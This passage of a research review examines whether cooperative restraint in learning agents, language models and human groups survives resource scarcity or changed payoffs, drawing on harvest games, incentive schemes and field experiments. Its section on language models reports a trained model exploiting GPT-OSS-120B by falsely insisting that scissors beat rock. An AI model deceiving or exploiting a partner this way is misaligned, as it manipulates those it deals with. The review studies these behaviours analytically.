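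Each model played in only three orchards, so small differences between models mean little, but the way Claude's restraint faded is informative. The orchard's rules stayed the same between rounds, and the agents' instructions told them to care only about their own scores, but their expectations of each other changed. They seem to have held back in order to harvest more later, then stopped once they expected others to take what they left.

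### Changing the supply and the speed of regrowth

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, varied scarcity directly in a simulated fishery with 2 to 64 agents, who could not attack each other. At each step, every agent chose how hard to fish, from 0 to 1, and catches rose with effort and the number of fish. In nearly all runs, they kept the growth rate fixed and varied how much stock the fishery could hold per agent.

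A nearly empty fishery multiplies its stock by about 2.7 per step, so it survives as long as the agents leave more than 1/2.7 of the fish, or 37%. The scarcity scale equals 1 at the stock size where everyone fishing at full effort would leave exactly that share. Above 1, the agents can't wipe out the fish even if they try. Below about 0.63, full effort by everyone removes all the fish in a single step. The experiments used values from 0.2 to 1.2.

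Some groups then received a signal, a number that cycled through a fixed sequence and had nothing to do with the fish. Four agents at a scarcity level of 0.5 had all fished at every step with about 40% effort. With the signal, they split into pairs that fished on alternate steps. Across the experiments, the signal widened the range of stock sizes that the agents could sustain by 46% on average. It raised total catches most when fish were scarce, and by less than 10% when fish were abundant. The agents also relied on it more in scarcity. Selfish learners can therefore coordinate better when supplies are smaller, if they have a way to take turns and no way to attack. As with Gathering, though, the researchers trained new agents at each scarcity level instead of moving experienced ones from plenty to shortage.

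Faster regrowth doesn't help if demand rises with it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) tested three families of language models that shared an energy reserve, and found that all three still depleted it when it refilled quickly but demand was higher to match. The speed at which a resource responds to use can also affect cooperation. In the simulations of *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), a resource that ran down quickly left learners in conditions that favoured defection, and cooperation stayed low, while a resource that responded slowly gave cooperation time to spread first.

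Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, came closer to testing whether agents keep their behaviour when the food supply changes. They let thousands of agents evolve in a version of the harvest game where food grew faster in some regions than in others. They then took 50 evolved agents and tested each one alone, with its neural network fixed, in small areas with more or less food. Nine of the 50 held back when food was plentiful and ate more greedily when it was scarce. The others showed no significant difference.

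The researchers had switched off regrowth in these tests, so waiting brought no extra food even in the rich area. The nine agents were applying a rule that had worked where they evolved, roughly "wait if there is plenty", which no longer applied when food was scarce. Each agent was alone, so the rule had nothing to do with sparing others. When the researchers allowed the agents to reproduce, the arrival of newcomers raised consumption for a while before the group slowed down again. These results come from a detailed analysis of one simulation, and three of the five simulations the researchers started had collapsed.

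### Is exclusion a form of aggression?

Firing at a rival to take its apples can fairly be called "aggression", but the word poorly describes the result in the harvest game, where the shooting kept the orchard alive. We also can't infer the agent's motive from the word, because an agent that cared about the group could have reason to shoot too.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured payoffs in a two-agent version of the game. Two agents that shared the orchard and sometimes waited for regrowth earned about 0.3 each per step (R). Two that stunned each other and stripped the trees earned 0.06 each. When only one attacked, it earned 0.9 (T) and its victim earned −0.01 (S). Agents therefore had two motives to attack, greed (0.9 exceeds 0.3) and fear (0.06 exceeds −0.01). But the payoffs fail the condition that 2R must exceed T + S, since 0.6 is less than 0.89,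 so the pair would earn more by taking turns excluding each other than by sharing.

An agent that attacks a peaceful partner gains 0.6 and the partner loses 0.31, so it would refrain only if it valued its partner's apples about 1.9 times as much as its own (a w of about 1.9). An agent that valued them equally would still attack. Attacking may raise the combined total partly because the agents share clumsily, and two that shared more skilfully might together collect as much as one can alone. Even so, tagging in such a game is not evidence of a low w. A concern for equality would give an agent a stronger reason not to attack than a concern for the total.

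Some of the tagging protected the orchard by excluding agents, but the rest was wasteful fighting. Perolat and colleagues compared groups with different numbers of taggers late in training and found that an agent always did better as a tagger, whatever the others did, so selfish agents would all end up tagging. Yet the average harvest was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, though a reviewer thought the peak was at six. Mohamed and colleagues saw an extreme case in a similar game, where one group of agents with a social preference in its reward collapsed into beam fights during longer training.

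Exclusion can also take gentler forms. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), half of the human participants paid to turn an open resource into private property. One version of the game in *SocialJax* (2025) assigns some players to prevent others from over-harvesting, which makes them more like wardens than raiders. We would need to know whom the agents of Perolat and colleagues tagged to tell which they resembled. Wardens would mostly tag agents about to strip a patch, while raiders would tag any agent between them and the apples, including neighbours leaving enough to grow back.

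## Agents trained to cooperate and then given different rewards or partners

The agents in Gathering and the harvest game were rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves, so any concern for a neighbour could have arisen only by accident. Other researchers have altered the training to make agents cooperate. Some make each agent's reward depend partly on how other agents do, which changes what the agent values. Others let agents transfer rewards to one another, so that an agent can gain more by cooperating while remaining as selfish as before. Researchers have tested such agents with larger or smaller rewards, on new maps and with new partners, but they have rarely changed the supply of the resource.

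### Building concern for others into the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues wrote inequity aversion into the rewards of learning agents as follows:

value = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The agents compare running totals in which older apples gradually count for less. Two agents rarely pick apples at the same moment, so comparing single steps would make whichever agent had just picked one look better off.

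With two agents, we can translate α and β into the weight on others, w. When an agent is ahead, its value is (1 − β) × own + β × other, so w is β/(1 − β). When it is behind, its value is (1 + α) × own − α × other, so w is −α/(1 + α). *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, which compares several of these methods, follows Hughes and colleagues in setting α to 5 and β to 0.05. This makes w about 0.05 for an agent that is ahead and −0.83 for one that is behind. An agent that is behind would give up one apple if its richer neighbour lost more than 1.2 as a result. A shortage would therefore make a mildly generous agent spiteful only if it left that agent behind the other.

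Social value orientation is a psychologist's term for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a formula for learning agents. They express the division as an angle and penalise an agent for straying from its target:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

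value = own reward − k × |target angle − reward angle|

The constant k sets how much the division matters. If an agent has three apples and the others average one, the angle is about 18°. Equal shares give 45°. A target of 0° favors the agent keeping everything, and a target of 90° favors everything going to the others.

The two formulas predict different responses to a shortage. If everyone's harvest halves, an inequity-averse agent's penalties halve too, so it makes the same choices as before. An agent with a target reward angle faces the same penalty as before, because the angle doesn't change, but it harvests only half as many apples. It should therefore become more willing to give up apples for the division it prefers. McKee and colleagues didn't test this, because they kept the rules of regrowth fixed.

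### Restraint in HarvestPatch and Cleanup

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents to play two games in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when an agent eats its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. In both games, an agent can fine another agent 50 points but loses 1 point itself.

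The table gives the average total reward of a group and its equality score, which is 1 when everyone earns the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a target of 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All with a target of 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All with a target of 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
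| Mixed targets averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

All-altruist populations (90°) harvested many apples, but a few agents got most of them. Each agent's reward favoured apples going to others, so most agents held back or cleaned while a minority specialised in eating. Mixed populations shared the harvest more evenly and, in Cleanup, also earned more.

The researchers then took one successful mixed population from each game and watched it play that game 100 more times. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. A target ten degrees higher went with a restraint score about 0.065 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with higher targets also kept further from the others, which helped avoid stripping a patch. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and set off for the river while more apples were still in view.

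All the agents in a game faced the same rules, so the differences in restraint probably came from their targets. But each game was tested with only one population, and the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. Their partners changed from game to game but always came from the same 30 agents.

### New maps and unfamiliar partners

In a later study, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained groups of six agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps of HarvestPatch, then tested them on 100 new maps without further learning. These agents had selfish rewards, and the researchers used social value orientation only in a side experiment on how varied a population's behaviour was. The main experiments therefore tested whether skill, rather than concern for others, carries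 over to new maps.

The agents' skill carried over to unfamiliar maps if they had trained on enough maps. The gap between their rewards on familiar and unfamiliar maps almost disappeared at around 1,000 training maps. An agent that has trained on one rich map and then harvests badly on a poor one may do so only because the map is unfamiliar. Researchers who test frozen agents in scarcity should therefore train them on many maps before drawing conclusions about their motives.

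To test unfamiliar partners, the researchers placed one agent in a group of five from a different population. The newcomer earned most if it had trained on a single map and joined a group that had trained on 10,000. It earned least if it had trained on many maps and joined a group that had trained on few. Perhaps the widely trained groups left more apples on the trees and a greedier newcomer took them. We can't tell, because the researchers reported what the newcomer earned but not how often anyone fired or stripped a patch. Training in a larger population made agents' behaviour more varied but had no effect on their rewards in HarvestPatch. (Melting Pot and Concordia, two later benchmarks, make unfamiliar partners the main test.)

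Each map had six agents and from 1 to 14 patches of different sizes, so some maps had far more apples per agent than others. McKee and colleagues didn't analyse this variation and averaged the rewards over all the test maps. They could have tested how frozen policies respond to scarcity by sorting the maps by number of apples and counting the shots and stripped patches on each.

### Payments of a fixed size

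Agents can also learn to cooperate if they reward each other for it. In the simplest version, gifting, each agent has an extra action that hands some reward to another. A more elaborate method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), has each agent learn how much to pay the others for what they do. In a third, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. With tokens, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma earns:

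| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + 2x | S + x |
| **Defect** | T − x | P |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, the condition is S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. The token has to meet both conditions, so it must be at least the larger of (T − R)/3 and P − S.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* uses a game with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Since (T − R)/3 is 1/3 and P − S is 1, the token must be worth at least 1. With a token of exactly 1, a player facing a cooperator earns 1 by cooperating and −1 by defecting, while a player facing a defector earns −2 either way.

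Multiplying every payoff by ten gives R = −10, S = −30, T = 0 and P = −20. The dilemma is the same, but the token must now be worth at least 10. With a token of 1, a player facing a cooperator earns −8 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. A player facing a defector earns −29 by cooperating and −20 by defecting. Defection is better in both cases, although the agents value the same things as before. Adding the same number to every payoff would not cause this problem, because both conditions depend only on differences between payoffs.

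LIO has a similar weakness. The researchers capped its payments at 3 in this game. Once the payoffs are multiplied by ten, a player gains 10 by defecting, whatever the other player does, so even the largest payment can't make cooperation worthwhile.

Inequity aversion fails for a different reason. An agent that defects on a cooperator finishes 3 ahead. With β = 0.05, the penalty for that lead is only 0.15, so the agent still does far better than the −1 it would get by cooperating. For cooperation to do at least as well, β would have to be at least (T − R)/(T − S), or 1/3. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change this ratio, so these agents defect both before and after the multiplication.

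### What happened when rewards changed during training

The same study tested these methods in four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma of 150 rounds, a coin game for two agents, the same coin game for four, and the harvest game for twelve. In the coin game, an agent gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Training lasted 4,000 epochs of ten games each, and the researchers ran every combination 20 times.

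They changed the rewards during training in four ways. The last column shows how large a token the Prisoner's Dilemma would require.

| Change | Size of rewards compared with the original | Token needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Grows from 1 to 5 times | 1 to 5 |
| Decay | Shrinks to about 2% | 1 down to 0.02 |
| Steps | 10 times at the start, then 11, 12 and 13 | 10 to 13 |
| Fading waves | Swings down to zero and back, with ever lower peaks | Never more than 1 |

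The researchers give varying supply and demand as one reason rewards might change, along with worn sensors and revised instructions. But they only multiplied every agent's rewards by the same number and, in the last case, added a constant of 0.001. They did not change how fast apples grew or how many coins appeared.

Agents with a fixed token of 1 were among the most cooperative while rewards stayed constant. Once rewards changed, their cooperation fell substantially in every case except the harvest game with steadily rising rewards, and in some cases they did worse than agents without payments. The token calculation explains this only where rewards rose steadily or changed in steps. Where rewards decayed or followed fading waves, a token of 1 was always large enough, yet cooperation still fell. Perhaps the tokens became so large compared with the game's own rewards that the agents learned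 about little besides the tokens.

LIO agents kept cooperating in the four-agent coin game but cooperated much less elsewhere. Selfish agents with no payments cooperated little to begin with, and they were unaffected because their learning method subtracted the average from each agent's returns and divided by the spread, so multiplying all the returns by the same factor or adding the same amount to them made no difference.

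### Payments that adjust to the rewards

The study's own method, called DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with a payment that the agents calculate from their rewards. It works in three steps:

1. After each action, an agent checks whether things went at least as well as it expected. If they did, it reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour takes its own average reward in the current epoch, subtracts the reported reward, and sends back the difference.
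3. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. An agent with several neighbours uses the lowest difference, which comes from whichever neighbour is worst off.

Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting on a cooperator. The defector reports 0. The cooperator has been averaging −3, so it sends back −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, which means that the two have swapped payoffs. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The players therefore learn from this matrix, which shows the row player's payoffs:

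| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | −3 | −2 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten also multiplies the payments by ten, so cooperation remains better.

The swap would also work in a shortage that changed some payoffs more than others, as long as the game remained a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an earlier example, an agent with w = 0.5 stopped cooperating when scarcity doubled the gain from defecting (R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 and T = 5). With DRIVE, a selfish agent in that game would earn 3 or 5 by cooperating and 0 or 2 by defecting. The researchers didn't test uneven payoff changes like this one.

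In the tests they did run, DRIVE agents learned to cooperate about as well under the first three changes as with constant rewards. Under the fading waves, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero, because good and bad actions then earned nearly the same reward. It recovered afterwards.

DRIVE's agents kept learning and exchanging payments throughout, so these results show that the incentives to cooperate survived, not that a trained disposition did. Freezing the policies would not have made this a better test, because the agents don't observe rewards when they choose actions. A frozen policy would behave the same whether an apple was worth 1 or 10, however selfish it was. Cutting the supply of apples is more informative, because an agent can see that fewer are left.

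The scheme also depends on honest reporting. In a two-player game, a defector that doesn't report its reward escapes the penalty and keeps its 0, while its partner keeps the −3. The agents in the experiments couldn't withhold reports, because the researchers built the exchange into their training. The researchers acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. If the exchange stopped, the original payoffs would return, and agents that kept learning would again have an incentive to defect.

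### A rule for dividing a resource that grows more slowly

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, varied supply, but the only agent they trained was a planner that divides the resource among the individuals who use it. Their simulated society is a network of 50 members, each at the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to the pools around them, the contents grow by half up to a limit, and the planner decides how much each member gets. Members then compare their earnings with those of a random neighbour and tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

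Members need a minimum stock to contribute. A member with four neighbours needs at least five units, and anyone with less has to defect. Scarcity can therefore end cooperation because members have too little to contribute, whatever their preferences. An observer who recorded only who contributed could mistake this lack of resources for selfishness.

When the planner divided every pool equally, members did as well by contributing nothing as by contributing, and cooperation collapsed. When it divided pools in proportion to contributions, about half the members cooperated. The rest received nothing, fell below the minimum and could never contribute again. On networks with a few highly connected members, a planner trained by reinforcement learning brought cooperation close to 100% within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, compared with 0.65 under proportional division.

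The researchers then approximated the planner with a simpler rule that mixes equal shares, proportional shares and a portion kept by the member at the centre. The mix depends on how much the pool's members own and how many neighbours the central member has. When resources are low, the rule moves partly towards equal shares in many pools, which keeps poor members above the minimum. Over 20,000 steps on new networks, this rule sustained cooperation on all four network types, while the original planner's results eventually declined on two.

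The simpler rule also held up when Oin and colleagues changed the capacity of the pools, their growth rate, the size of the network and the randomness of copying, while the planner's results fluctuated more. But the researchers helped the rule adjust by first dividing everyone's resources by the level that full cooperation could theoretically sustain under the new conditions. The rule therefore treated a member at half that level the same way whether the limit was high or low. An agent that met an unexpected shortage would not have the new level to divide by.

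Capacity and growth also stayed constant within each simulation, so no society went from plenty to shortage. Members kept copying whatever earned more, so the results show that a good sharing rule can keep cooperation profitable at different levels of supply, but not whether members would cooperate at a loss.

### Language models that learn greed

Unlike the other agents here, language models often cooperate before anyone trains them on a game, because they have learned from human writing and from training in how to treat users. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this tendency survives reinforcement learning that rewards each model for its own score. It used small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, each playing against copies of itself.

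One of the games was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers removed its name and labelled the actions A and B so that the models couldn't just rely on descriptions of the game in their training data. Every model began with more than the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it during training. In two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the other models became greedy without first doing better.

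The models behaved like agents with a fixed habit, which fades when learning continues and defecting earns more. Nothing became scarcer during training, and the partners were equally greedy copies, so a cooperative habit can disappear without a shortage.

The restraint that the models lost required little sacrifice in one of the bargaining games, Trust-and-Split. Two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If both claim all the coins, they get five each. By claiming them all too, the player with the losing hand gains 5 and its partner loses 50, so a player with a w of just over 0.1 would let the partner have them.

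### Language models that cooperate at a loss, or retaliate

Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' scores, equivalent to setting w to 1, and then paired them with greedy models. They trained a third group of models with Advantage Alignment, described below. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
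|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum, with a copy | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum, with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with a copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, with one trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The models trained on the sum kept cooperating with greedy partners even though they earned less by doing so. A greedy player in their position would have earned 27.5 points, so they gave up about 10 points per round, and their partners gained about 23. An agent that weights its partner's points by w would accept that exchange if w were above roughly 0.43. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that cooperation can persist after training when it starts to lower the cooperator's own score. The result is equally consistent with the preference that the researchers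 put into the reward and with a fixed habit of cooperating. A game where the partner gained less than the cooperator gave up would distinguish the two, because an agent with w = 1 would stop cooperating.

Advantage Alignment trains a model to treat its partner according to how things have been going. An action's "advantage" is how much better the player did after it than in comparable games. The method replaces the usual learning signal with:

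signal = own advantage + v × partner's advantage

v = c × d × (sum of own earlier advantages, with older ones counting for less)

Here c sets the strength of the effect, d is the discount per round, and v acts as a weight on the partner that can be positive or negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers used c = 0.5 and d = 0.9. If the previous round brought an advantage of 1 and earlier rounds brought none, v is about 0.4, and training favours actions that help the partner. With −1 instead, v is about −0.4, and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

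The resulting models play something close to tit-for-tat. They cooperate with copies of themselves, punish greedy partners and forgive those that start cooperating again. They also take some advantage of models that cooperate unconditionally (last row of the table), so they seem to have learned a conditional rule rather than a general concern for others. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

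The researchers then froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new, selfish model against it in Trust-and-Split. The new model learned to cooperate because the frozen model retaliated against greed. When the frozen partner was instead OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the new model learned to exploit it. For example, it insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Cooperating by default was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation with a partner that was learning to exploit it.

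Training sometimes failed. Two of the eight Qwen runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greed, and three runs with Olmo, a model from another family, broke down into malformed text. The researchers changed only the partner, not the number of coins or their possible values. In a shortage, a model that retaliates might have trouble telling a partner that has turned greedy from one that takes more because it has too little.

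## People sharing a resource that shrinks

Researchers have rarely cut the supply of a resource that a group of artificial agents was already sharing, but they have done so several times with groups of people, often farmers or fishers who live off such resources. Some participants took more after a cut and others took less. The results differ partly because the cuts changed the payoffs in different ways and partly because the researchers measured restraint differently.

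### Cutting the supply for people already sharing it

An experiment in rural Colombia is the closest human counterpart to moving a trained agent from plenty into scarcity. In *Exogenous degradation in the commons*, Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2015) had every participant harvest from a pool of the same size for ten rounds. They then cut the pool mildly for some people, strongly for others, and temporarily for a third group, and left it unchanged for a comparison group. People took more after strong cuts, whether the supply dropped sharply and stayed low or fell in stages. Those whose pool shrank and then recovered also took more than the comparison group.

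*Does Water Scarcity Lead to Overuse?* (Blanco and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that when the pool shrank moderately, people reduced their harvests, but only after a while. When the pool became small enough for the group to empty, they immediately took more.

People's incentives change when a shared pool becomes small enough to empty. Suppose five people may each take up to 8 units per round. If the pool holds 60 units, 20 will remain even if everyone takes the maximum. If it holds 30, four people can empty it and leave the fifth with nothing. Someone who held back before might now take more for fear of getting nothing, without having become greedier. A larger harvest therefore doesn't show that people cared less about each other.

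When the pool rebounded to its original size, people didn't return to their earlier behaviour. Payoffs alone can't easily explain this, because the rules were the same as in the first ten rounds. Someone with a fixed weight on others (w) and unchanged expectations would have gone back to behaving as before. A fall in w could explain the change, but so could a rule of cooperating only if others do, since people had just seen the group take more. Unlike an agent with a frozen policy, the participants could also learn from every round.

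Fishers in southern Thailand reacted differently to a cut in a shared resource. In *The role of resource dependency for sharing increasingly scarce resources*, Lindahl, Schill and Jarungrattanapong (2021) had 328 of them play a fishing game in groups of four. The stock started at 50 fish, each worth 10 baht (about 31 US cents), and regrew between rounds. After up to six rounds, the researchers reset the stock to 50 and slowed its regrowth moderately for 24 groups and severely for 32, leaving it unchanged for the other 26. The fishers could talk freely throughout, but they couldn't see each other's individual catches.

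Five of the ten communities depended almost entirely on fishing. In the other five, people could also earn money in plantations, tourism or fish processing. The table shows the average number of fish left after each catch in the second stage, calculated from Lindahl and colleagues' estimates.

| Regrowth | Communities with other income | Communities dependent on fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.0 | 23.7 |
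| Moderately slower | 22.2 | 16.2 |
| Severely slower | 20.1 | 21.8 |

The dependent communities left more fish than the others under normal regrowth, but fewer when regrowth was moderately slower. Under severe scarcity, the two kinds of community behaved alike. Because fewer fish grew back, a group had to catch less to keep the stock at the same level, so the groups facing severe scarcity were probably limiting their catch. Lindahl and colleagues suggest that dependence has opposing effects, since people who live only from fishing need today's catch more but also have more to lose if the stock collapses. That could explain the pattern, but it doesn't predict why the need for income would be the stronger influence under moderate scarcity and caution the stronger one under severe scarcity. Only 12 groups from each kind of community faced moderate scarcity, so the reversal needs to be replicated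 before anyone relies on it much.

The fishers also reacted in the first round after the change, when they knew that regrowth had slowed but not by how much. Groups from communities with other income left about 35 fish, compared with 29 in similar groups whose regrowth hadn't changed. In dependent communities the estimated effect was only about 1.4 fish, but the data are too noisy to establish that the two kinds of community differed.

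A strong cut may have increased harvests in Colombia but not in Thailand because it gave only the Colombian users a new opportunity to empty the pool. They could empty it only after it had shrunk enough, while each Thai fisher could ask for the entire stock in any round, before or after the cut. In Thailand, slower regrowth increased the losses from overfishing, because the stock took longer to recover. Talking may also have helped the Thai groups agree on limits, but all of them could talk, so the experiment can't show how much difference that made.

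### Starting with a small pool

*Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons* (Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau, 2008) compared groups that began with different amounts. The researchers divided 96 students at a Spanish university into groups of four and gave each group a pool of 2,400, 1,200 or 600 points. In each of up to 20 rounds, every student divided 20 points between two projects, which amounted to harvesting and conserving. Each point put into harvesting earned the student 2 points and took 3 from the pool, while each point put into conserving earned the student 1 and added 0.75 to the pool. The game ended early if the pool ran out; otherwise, the group shared what was left after the last round. The students could see their group's average harvest but couldn't talk.

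A student who moves one point from conserving to harvesting gains 1 point immediately but leaves the pool 3.75 points smaller. If the pool survives to the end, each group member receives about 0.94 points less. The student ends up 0.06 points ahead, while the other three lose 2.81 between them. A concern for others (w) of just over 0.02 is therefore enough to favour conserving.

This calculation depends on the pool surviving. A student who expects the others to empty it has no final payout to protect, and can earn twice as much per point by harvesting before then. So two students with the same w could make opposite choices because they expect different things of their group.

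Students with smaller pools harvested less throughout. But in every condition, four of the eight groups emptied their pool before the last round, so starting with four times as many points didn't improve a group's chances of having any left.

Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, found less cooperation under scarcity in a game about cutting trees in a communally managed forest in Ethiopia. They suggest that people who started with more trees found it easier to establish a norm of reciprocity, in which each person holds back because the others do. Men in particular overharvested when trees were scarce. Osés-Eraso and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, so the gender difference may depend on the setting.

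Like the Gathering experiments, both studies compared groups that began in different conditions, so they can't show whether reciprocity established in a large forest would survive a fire. The Colombian and Thai experiments come closer to testing this, because people first shared a well-supplied resource.

### Harvesting less but taking a larger share

A group can catch fewer fish in a shortage and still overfish. Suppose that after each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to a maximum of 100. The table compares a catch from a full lake with a catch after half the fish have died.

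| | 100 fish in the lake | 50 fish in the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | 40 | 30 |
| Share of the stock caught | 40% | 60% |
| Fish left | 60 | 20 |
| Fish in the next round | 100 | 40 |

The catch has fallen by a quarter, but its share of the stock has risen from 40% to 60%, so a researcher would report more restraint by counting fish and less by measuring shares. The smaller catch caused the stock to decline, although the larger one had left enough fish to refill the lake. The group could have kept the stock at 50 by catching no more than 25.

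In the 2008 Spanish experiment, Osés-Eraso and colleagues calculated how much each student could harvest per round if the pool was to last until the end. The limit was 12 points with the largest pool, 8 with the middle one and 6 with the smallest. Average harvests stayed close to these limits. When the researchers divided each group's harvest by its limit, the differences between the three conditions disappeared, so students with smaller pools took less but were no more careful relative to the limit. Lindahl and colleagues list this study, along with a 2007 experiment by two of the same researchers, as evidence that scarcity can make people more cautious. In the 2008 study, students did harvest fewer points when the pool was smaller, but the proportion of groups that saved their pool was no higher.

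The choice of measure can't explain the Colombian result. People there harvested more from a smaller pool, so their share of it also rose.

### Shortages caused by nature or by other users

A pool may be small because it started small or because its users have drained it. To compare the two cases, Osés-Eraso and colleagues divided the points remaining in a pool by the number of rounds left. When this figure was between 20 and 30, students who had started with the largest pool harvested about 14 points per round, compared with 8 for those who had started with the middle pool and 7 for those with the smallest.

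The comparison matches the greediest of the groups that started rich with fairly ordinary groups that started poor, so it does not establish that people used to plenty adapt badly to scarcity. The largest pool started with 120 points per remaining round, and a group could reduce that to between 20 and 30 only by harvesting heavily. The smallest pool started at 30, so even moderate harvesting could bring a group into the same range. To separate the effect of a shortage's cause from the effect of the kind of people who bring it about, researchers would have to impose the same shortage on randomly chosen groups and vary the explanation they give for it.

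At a given level of scarcity, students also harvested more after their pool had shrunk in the previous round and less after it had grown. A fall of 100 points was associated with each student harvesting one to three more points in the next round, depending on the statistical method. Students who saw the pool shrinking may have expected it to run out and taken what they could. The pool may also have shrunk because students were already harvesting a lot, and they then continued to do so.

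Osés-Eraso and colleagues also describe an earlier single-round experiment in which people took turns harvesting. People harvested less when the resource was scarce, and the reduction was larger when the environment had caused the scarcity than when other people had. That fits a conditional rule, because someone who sees that others have already taken too much has less reason to hold back for them.

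### When a larger pool makes people greedier

More of a resource can also reduce cooperation. In *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist?*, Leibbrandt and Lynham (2017) gave groups of three a pool of either $20 or $100. In each period, each person could claim any amount. If the claims exceeded the money left in the pool, the researchers divided that money in proportion to the claims. Up to a fifth of the original pool then moved from the unclaimed money into a shared account, where it grew by half. The group split this account equally at the end. Play lasted until the pool was empty, which took at most five periods.

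If a person leaves a dollar in the pool and nobody else claims it, it becomes $1.50, and each of the three people gets 50 cents. Claiming it would give that person 50 cents more and the other two a dollar less between them, so the person should leave it only if their w is at least 1/2. The calculation is the same for both pools, so a person with a fixed w and fixed expectations should claim the same share of $100 as of $20.

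People didn't behave that way. The table shows what they did in the first period.

| | $20 pool | $100 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the pool claimed | 37% | 68% |
| People who claimed nothing | 45% | 19% |
| People who claimed everything | 26% | 58% |

Leibbrandt and Lynham had expected this, reasoning that people cooperate less when it costs them more. A person whose partners claim nothing can take the whole pool at once instead of waiting for a share of the account. Holding back would cost that person $10 with the small pool and $50 with the large one. Someone might give up $10 for the satisfaction of behaving decently, but not $50. That satisfaction doesn't grow with the benefit to others, so multiplying their payoffs by a constant w can't represent it. Fear is another possible explanation, because a person who expects the others to grab a $100 pool has good reason to claim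 a share before it disappears.

The result is consistent with the agents in Gathering staying peaceful when apples were plentiful. Those agents had as many apples as they could pick, whereas most people can always use more money. Increasing the supply removes the temptation to take from others only when people have all they want or can use. Until then, a larger supply can mean there is more to take.

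The effect of stakes also seems to depend on the game. Leibbrandt and Lynham note that two earlier studies of contributions to a shared fund found no significant effect of larger stakes. The resource in those studies was restored every round, whereas groups in Leibbrandt and Lynham's game could use it up permanently.

### Votes and sanctions

Leibbrandt and Lynham let other groups vote on how much of the pool to protect in each period before anyone made a claim. The median vote was binding. Voting reversed the effect of pool size. In the first period, people claimed 18% of the small pool but 9% of the large one. The difference came mostly from the votes, as 73% of people with the large pool voted to protect all of it in that period, compared with 52% of those with the small pool.

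A selfish person could have voted the same way. If all three people claim the whole $100, each gets about $33, but if they protect it until the end, each gets $50. The vote let people hold back only if the others had to as well, so it removed the fear of being the only one to do so. When some money was left unprotected, people claimed roughly two-thirds of it in the first period, whatever the size of the pool.

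For the small pool, that was much more than the 37% that people claimed in groups without a vote. Leibbrandt and Lynham suggest that introducing a formal rule made people less willing to hold back voluntarily. Alternatively, groups that voted against full protection may have contained more people who wanted to take the money.

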